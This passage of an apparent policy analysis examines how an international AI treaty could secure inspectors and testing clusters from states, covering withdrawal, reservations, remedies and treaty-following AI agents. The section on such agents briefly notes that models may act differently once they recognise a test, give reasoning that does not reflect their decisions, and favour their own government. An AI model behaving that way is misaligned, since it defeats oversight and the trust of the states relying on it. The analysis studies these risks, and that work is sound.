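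In January 2010 the court struck down the whole of one order and part of another. The first let the Treasury freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect, although resolution 1373 covered people who actually committed or helped terrorism. The second applied the UN's own list and left people on it with no effective way to challenge their inclusion in court. The judges held that ministers can override fundamental rights only if Parliament expressly authorises it, and that such general words in a statute are not enough.

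The government asked the court to suspend its decision, but the judges refused. Within two weeks, Parliament passed a temporary Act to restore the invalid freezes, and it replaced this with a permanent Act in December 2010. The permanent Act protects suspects better because it requires reasonable belief instead of suspicion for a lasting freeze and gives them a right of appeal. The government also made new regulations for the UN list.

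*Ahmed* suggests that the 1946 Act would be a poor basis for AI inspections, even if the Security Council ordered them. The Act is worded only in general terms, while inspectors would want to enter private laboratories and read confidential code. Britain could not use the Act to implement an AI treaty made outside the UN. If Britain wants its AI Security Institute to inspect companies for an international body, Parliament should specify in a statute which sites inspectors may enter, what they may copy and how a company can appeal.

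### China

China's leaders would have little trouble getting an AI treaty approved. The State Council, the country's cabinet, negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law on treaty procedure, these include political treaties and any treaty that conflicts with a Chinese statute, while the State Council can approve many others itself. The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, decides by a simple majority of its members and rarely rejects what the Communist Party's leadership supports. The Shanghai agreement on AI cooperation was approved only about four months after it was signed.

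China may take some time to carry out a treaty. Its constitution has no general rule on whether treaties override statutes, so the result depends on the subject and on the legislation in force. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official permission, and it is unclear whether an international AI body would count as such an authority. Drafters should ask China to change or clarify the law before the treaty takes effect, because Chinese companies could otherwise refuse to hand over records.

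China has preferred to promise capacity without binding itself to supply it, as its standby force for UN peacekeeping shows. In September 2015, Xi Jinping announced at the UN that China would join the UN's new readiness register and create a force of 8,000 soldiers. China registered the force two years later, with 28 units that included infantry battalions, helicopter units and field hospitals. Thirteen of the units passed a UN assessment in 2018. China did not conclude a special agreement under Article 43, so it can still refuse each request.

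The registration gave the UN much better information than a speech would have, and the assessments showed that some of the units met its standards. But China has never had close to 8,000 soldiers in UN missions at one time, and it has chosen where to send the ones it provided. It could easily offer AI inspectors through a similar register. The obstacle to a binding duty is political, because nothing in Chinese constitutional law prevents one.

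### Japan's Article 9

In Article 9 of its 1947 constitution, Japan renounces war and "the threat or use of force as means of settling international disputes", and declares that it will never maintain armed forces. Successive governments have interpreted the article as allowing the minimum force necessary for self-defence, which is how they justify the Self-Defense Forces. When Japan applied to join the UN in 1952, it promised to honour the Charter "by all means at its disposal", and many Japanese officials and scholars have read these words as a hint that Japan would not supply combat troops.

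Japan sent money instead of troops to the Gulf War in 1991 and received little credit for it. In 1992 parliament passed a law that allows the Self-Defense Forces to join peacekeeping under five conditions. The fighting parties must have agreed to a ceasefire and consented to the Japanese presence, the mission must be impartial, Japan must be free to withdraw if these conditions fail, and its personnel may use weapons only within narrow limits. The first units went to Cambodia that year. The government normally needs parliament's approval in advance for some tasks, including ceasefire monitoring by troops.

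In 2015 Japan's parliament allowed the country to use force to help a close partner under attack if the attack threatens Japan's own survival and there is no other suitable way to respond. It also allowed peacekeepers to use weapons to rescue others, within limits. Most constitutional scholars who spoke out at the time considered the first change, on collective self-defence, unconstitutional, but Japan's Supreme Court has not struck it down. A distant data centre training a forbidden model would be very unlikely to meet the test for using force unless it was already part of an attack.

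Japan can lend experts without violating Article 9 of its constitution. Members of the Self-Defense Forces have worked for the OPCW since 1997, and one of their retired generals was the first head of its inspectorate. Japan could therefore promise civilian and military AI inspectors, a testing cluster, and export controls on the chipmaking equipment its companies produce. A duty to help destroy an illegal data centre abroad would normally be unconstitutional, so Japan would have to reject that part of a treaty or amend Article 9. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of all members of each house and a majority in a referendum, and Japan has never amended its constitution.

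## Refusal, withdrawal and remedies

Japan could not lawfully promise to help destroy a foreign data centre, so it would try to exclude that duty before joining an AI treaty. States that have already joined may find lawful reasons to withhold their inspectors, and some will refuse without a lawful reason. International law allows several responses to a refusal, but most take months or years, while the example clause gives states 72 hours to provide what they promised.

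### Reservations and exceptions

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or ratifying a treaty to exclude or change the effect of some of the treaty's terms for that state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. A government could use one to replace the 72-hour deadline with thirty days. Other parties could object, but their objections would not bind that government to the original deadline.

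The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, yet the US Congress let the President refuse inspections on security grounds. A ban on reservations is useful, but it cannot stop a state from passing a law that conflicts with the treaty. An AI treaty could ban reservations to its provisions on inspectors and reports, and put armed enforcement in a separate protocol that Japan could decline to join.

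Security exceptions let a state refuse after it has joined. World trade rules, for example, allow a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. The United States has long argued that only the government concerned can judge whether the exception applies. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, although it accepted Russia's defence. Panels ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs in 2022. The United States rejected the rulings and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had any judges.

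A state has even more discretion if it owes only what it considers possible or necessary. Under NATO's mutual defence clause, each ally takes "such action as it deems necessary", so an ally can comply without sending troops. If an AI treaty asked for inspectors "within its capabilities", a government could let its roster shrink and then truthfully report that it had nobody to send. The example clause avoids this by fixing the number of inspectors.

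### Notice periods and North Korea's exit

If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention lets a state leave only if every party agrees, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. In 1997, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Secretariat replied that North Korea could not leave without the consent of all the other parties, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the covenant. Governments rarely accept arms control treaties that are this hard to leave, so most include an exit clause.

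| Treaty | Notice | Reasons the state must give | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | Extraordinary events that have jeopardised its supreme interests | North Korea, 2003 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same | None |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Six months | The same | Not in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | The same | United States, 2002 |
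| UN climate convention | One year | None | The United States ordered its withdrawal in January 2026 |

North Korea ended inspections before it gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In December 2002 the United States and an international consortium suspended deliveries of heavy fuel oil to the country over a suspected uranium enrichment programme. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Today Marks 20 Years Since North Korea's NPT Withdrawal*, North Korea responded by announcing the restart of its nuclear facilities, removing the IAEA's cameras and seals at Yongbyon, and expelling three inspectors. It announced its withdrawal on 10 January 2003.

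In 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It argued that it had already served almost all of that period in 1993, when it gave notice and then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, thought that the short notice did not necessarily invalidate the withdrawal, because the treaty words the notice requirement as a promise, not a condition. A state that could show harm from the short notice would be entitled to reparation, but only "in theory". The generally held view, according to NTI, is that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, though the treaty's parties have never said so. By that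 date, the Acronym Institute reports, China and Russia had blocked a Security Council statement about the withdrawal.

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty also removed the legal basis for inspections, because its inspection agreement with the IAEA lasted only as long as its membership of the treaty. Kirgis points out that the agreement had survived North Korea's departure from the IAEA itself in 1994. An AI treaty could keep inspection rights in a separate agreement that continues for some years after a state leaves the treaty.

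Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can stop a state from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joyner argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that each party judges its own reasons for leaving and need only act in good faith. He cites the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which President George W. Bush justified by general changes in the world instead of specific extraordinary events. No government disputed the United States' right to leave.

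Bunn and Rhinelander, in *NPT Withdrawal*, reply that the drafters deliberately limited the right to withdraw. The drafters took most of the exit clause from the 1963 test ban treaty, but added a duty to notify the Security Council and give it reasons. When Brazil complained that the duty restricted withdrawal, the Soviet negotiator agreed and cited the Council's responsibility for peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or prohibit it.

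Joyner has the better reading of the treaty, since its text twice leaves the judgement to the withdrawing state. But the Security Council's power comes from the UN Charter, not the treaty. In October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Council ordered the country to meet the obligations of the treaty's parties, but it ignored the order.

Governments have not managed to tighten the exit rules since then. In 2004 Germany proposed that a state in breach of the treaty be barred from withdrawing. The United Nations listed measures on withdrawal as a topic for the treaty's 2026 review conference, but the conference ended without agreement, mainly because of a dispute over Iran. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran also blocked a procedural agreement on strengthening the review process.

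Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. In September 130 members of its parliament called for withdrawal, citing attacks on nuclear sites under international safeguards. They claimed supervision had become "a tool for identifying and targeting" Iran's strengths, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. In early October Iran was still a party, and its foreign ministry promised to keep its obligations for as long as it remained one, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* On 23 November the head of the parliament's national security committee said members had already drafted and registered withdrawal bills and would pass them quickly if the leadership decided to leave, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg.

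States could make the same complaint about an AI body. A register of large clusters would help an attacker, and the MIRI draft allows parties to destroy hardware in extreme cases.

The example clause has no exit provision. Drafters could require twelve months' notice and state that any call made during those months remains binding. A year would also give the leaving state time to stockpile chips, so other parties should limit its purchases from the day it gives notice. But North Korea's example suggests a determined government would expel the inspectors before formally withdrawing.

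### When the President leaves alone

The US Constitution sets out how the country enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1978 President Carter gave notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case the following year without deciding whether he had the power to do this. Four justices considered the question political, and a fifth thought it too early for a court to intervene because Congress had not formally opposed the President.

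Supporters of presidential power argue that the President conducts foreign relations and that the Constitution gives the Senate a vote only on joining a treaty. Opponents answer that a treaty is part of the supreme law of the land, and a President cannot repeal other laws alone. It is odd that joining a treaty can require 67 senators when one person can leave it. In practice, presidents have usually prevailed, since Congress rarely resists and courts avoid ruling on the question. A President's notice of withdrawal is also normally valid under international law, even if its legality under US law is disputed.

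Congress has tried to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties. In 2019 it required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The first Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional. A 2023 law, which has not been tested in court, forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress.

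On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), relies on his general authority under the Constitution and laws. It covers the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved in 1992, and the International Law Commission, the expert body that drafted the standard rules on what a state owes after breaking a treaty.

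The list includes neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, so it is weak evidence that the United States is abandoning international inspections. Its definition of withdrawal is more worrying for an AI body, because withdrawing from a UN entity means that US agencies stop participating or paying "to the extent permitted by law". A President could deprive an AI body of American staff and money within days without formally leaving the treaty, so the treaty's notice period would offer no practical protection.

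Conditions set by Congress may not help much either. When Congress approved US membership in the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided the United States paid what it owed for that year. The United States left in January 2026 with dues unpaid.

An AI statute could copy the NATO law and also keep the domestic duties in force until Congress repealed them. American companies would still have to report their chips to a federal agency after a President withdrew from the treaty, though that agency might no longer send the reports abroad. If a later government rejoined, it would at least not have to rebuild the chip register.

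### Remedies for a breach

A state that is still a party but sends no inspectors, with no listed ground for refusal, must end the breach and repair the damage under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which courts mostly treat as a statement of customary law. The cost of the missing inspectors would be small, about $830,000 a month for twenty inspectors at $500,000 a year each. If a forbidden model later caused a disaster, the damage could be enormous, but the injured states would have to prove that these particular inspectors would have prevented it. Drafters could avoid that dispute by setting a fixed payment for each day of delay.

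Other states may respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats. An injured state may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade concession it owes the other state. It must first ask that state to comply, and its countermeasures must be proportionate and not involve force. It is unclear who would count as injured when a state breaches its obligations to an international body. The International Law Commission also left open whether uninjured states can take countermeasures on behalf of a group, so an AI treaty should specify who may respond.

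If a state refuses to supply its share, withholding inspectors in return would be the most obvious countermeasure and probably the worst, because it can end inspections on both sides. This happened under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. In June 2023 the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, calling this a countermeasure. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could inspect the other. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation*.

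Suspending the treaty has a similar drawback. It protects states that have kept their promises, but it also frees the offender from the duty that the other parties want it to perform. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can unanimously agree to suspend a multilateral treaty, or to expel the offender from it, for a material breach. A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others, as it can in disarmament, any of them can suspend its own obligations.

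An organisation can instead take away a member's privileges. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, after investigators had found that the Syrian air force used chemical weapons in 2017. The measure came four years after the attacks, but it did not release Syria from any duty, so it suits a standby commitment better than suspending the treaty would.

The UN Charter penalizes unpaid dues more automatically. Under Article 19, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears equal what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Small debtors have repeatedly lost their votes this way. The Soviet Union and France reached the limit in the mid-1960s because of a dispute over peacekeeping costs, and the Assembly avoided formal votes for almost a whole session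 to postpone a confrontation. In August 1965 the United States stopped insisting on the penalty and reserved the right to make similar exceptions for itself.

Article 19 of the UN Charter suspends a state's vote only for unpaid dues and does not affect votes in the Security Council. An AI treaty could go further by suspending a state's vote on the AI council as soon as it failed to supply capacity when called on. Since no state can block a call alone, the penalty would matter mainly to states that need allies on the council.

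The International Court of Justice could declare a refusal illegal, but only if the refusing state had consented to its jurisdiction. States can consent case by case, through a clause in a treaty, or through a general declaration. Fewer than half of UN members have a general declaration in force, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that does. The United States ended its declaration in 1986, after Nicaragua used it to sue over American support for rebels. A clause in the AI treaty would give the court jurisdiction over the major powers if they accepted it. The AI body could not bring the case itself, because only states can be parties before the court.

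A full case at the International Court of Justice takes years, but the court can order temporary measures much faster. On 2 March 1999, Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom officials had not told of his right to consular help. The next day, the court ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that day. The court later confirmed that such orders are binding, but the United States can veto Security Council action to enforce them, as it can with the court's judgments.

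Speed is only part of the difficulty. A forbidden training run could finish before most governments had formally protested, but even an instant judgment against a state that withheld its engineers would depend on that state to carry it out. Remedies can make future refusals less attractive, but to get inspectors to a site quickly, the body needs people or machines that the refusing government does not control.

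### Placing capacity in advance

States can reduce that dependence most directly by handing over capacity before the body calls for it. Governments could second inspectors for two years at a time, as EU states do with border guards, and give the body its own testing cluster. The IAEA similarly owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can supply to a country whose normal supply has failed for political reasons. The donors have already paid for this fuel and cannot withhold it in a crisis.

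Where a testing cluster is located matters as much as who owns it. The IAEA's cameras at Yongbyon could not stop North Korea from removing them, although their removal served as a warning. A cluster should therefore be outside the countries most likely to be investigated. If American models could be tested only in the United States, however, the cluster would have to be there, and the US government could seize it.

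States also tend to give up resident inspectors when relations improve. Wasil and colleagues note that New START dropped the permanent monitors that an earlier treaty had placed at missile factories, possibly because of their cost and greater trust between the United States and Russia. When Russia stopped admitting inspectors in 2022, the United States had no resident monitors at Russian missile factories.

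Chips in an AI body's cluster would become outdated, and governments could recall seconded staff unless their contracts were with the body. The cluster would also need its own monitoring, because a thousand H100s, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, would be enough for the body itself to break the MIRI limit.

### More contributors than the body needs

Another approach is to arrange more help than any one call requires. If 30 states each kept 20 inspectors ready, a call for 100 inspectors would succeed even if 25 states refused. Suppose also that three states each hold a testing cluster and each would supply it in 70% of crises. If their decisions were independent, the chance of getting at least one cluster would be 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%.

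Governments rarely decide independently, however. All nineteen governments with troops on standby in 1994 declined to send them to Rwanda, and a threat of retaliation from a major power would discourage many contributors at once. Each might also hold back because it expects others to contribute. The body should choose contributors with different allies and trading partners, which would improve reliability more than just adding more of them. Extra contributors cannot replace capacity that only one state has, such as Dutch control over ASML's exports.

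### Automatic loss of benefits

An AI treaty could make a state's access to imported chips conditional on meeting its treaty obligations. If a state failed to supply capacity when called on, exporting states would stop licensing advanced chips to it after, say, seven days, unless two-thirds of the council voted to continue licensing. Nobody would have to organise a majority to impose sanctions, and the refusing state would know the consequence in advance.

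The fuel oil dispute is a warning about such penalties. North Korea reacted to the loss of its deliveries by ending the inspections that the other side wanted. It may have intended to leave even without the cut-off, but a sudden and complete loss gives a government little further reason to cooperate. A gradual reduction that ended as soon as the inspectors arrived would be safer.

Some benefits are also impossible to take back. France suggested in 2004 that a state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty should return nuclear materials and technology it had acquired as a member. Bunn and Rhinelander doubted that North Korea would have had to give up much, because it had copied its reactor from a published British design and probably mined most of the uranium itself. AI chips are easier to count than knowledge, but they keep working after exports stop. Germany's proposal to keep such equipment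 under inspection after a state leaves would suit them better. Members could accept that condition when they bought the chips.

The penalty relies on a promise by the few exporting states, which might hesitate to punish an important customer or ally. Poorer states worry that they could lose their chips even if they comply. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of AI agents that obey treaties, notes that countries behind in AI may doubt promises of shared benefits, since a leading country could abandon those promises once its advantage had grown. A state that expects this has less reason to send inspectors. Delivering some benefits in advance would help, but it would also weaken the penalty.

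### AI agents that obey a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that a state build its commitment into software by deploying AI agents that follow its instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would identify the relevant provisions, interpret them, consulting rulings by an agreed arbitral body if the text was unclear, and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk exceeded an agreed level. The aim is to let states trust one another's conduct with fewer intrusive inspections.

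Most of the proposal is about stopping forbidden acts, whereas a standby commitment requires a state to do something. The study allows for treaties that compel action, and notes that other states would soon notice if an agent failed to make a regular transfer. An agent could plausibly send the 90-day chip reports, release time on a testing cluster after a council vote, or reject an export licence, but it could not make an engineer travel. It might also share information that a minister wanted to withhold, which would make the commitment more credible but governments less willing to adopt it.

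The technical objections are serious. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges many of them and considers today's agents too unreliable for direct use in this role. Models can behave well when they recognise a test and differently afterwards, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they reached a decision. In a 2025 international law competition, AI-written arguments earned average to superior scores, but judges found their substantive analysis lacking. An agent might also favour interpretations that suit its own government, or reason that the treaty does not bind it because it is not a party. The study suggests closing that loophole by naming the agents in the treaty and treating their acts as acts of the state.

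States could also try to manipulate the sources an agent relies on. The study cites a pro-Russian network that published up to 10,000 articles a day, apparently to influence chatbots. Chatbots then repeated false claims in about a third of tests. An agent that used only authenticated treaty records would be less exposed to such manipulation.

Even if the software worked perfectly, a government that controls the computers could switch off or replace a treaty-following AI agent. This weakens the suggestion in *Treaty-Following AI* that such agents could make promises to share benefits nearly irrevocable. Other states would need to verify which version was running, which again requires inspectors or trusted hardware. The paper also leaves open how withdrawal should work. For now, ordinary software that sends agreed data on fixed dates would provide much of the benefit while requiring far less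 legal judgement.

### Who can afford to refuse

If a small state refused to supply its share of, say, twenty inspectors, the body would hardly be affected, because others could replace them. Automatic penalties could hurt the state a good deal, particularly if it imported all its chips and needed the body's help to test models. The penalties would therefore work best against the countries whose cooperation mattered least, and developing countries would have good reason to call the system unfair. A small state might still refuse if a powerful neighbour threatened to do it more harm than the penalties could.

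The position is almost reversed for the United States or China. Either could lose its vote, pay a fixed penalty and carry on, and it would be hard to cut the United States off from chips that its own companies design. The body might lose access to most of the records and experts it needed. The main deterrent for either country would be the other's reaction. If the United States kept its inspectors at home, China might stop reporting its clusters, and each would lose information about the other's training runs. This would deter them only while both governments wanted the limits to survive.

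The Netherlands is a smaller state, but its refusal would matter a great deal because it controls ASML's exports. Because it depends on trade and alliances, its partners could press it to comply, but China or the United States could also press it to refuse. An AI treaty should protect such a country by requiring the other parties to share its losses if it faces retaliation for answering a call.
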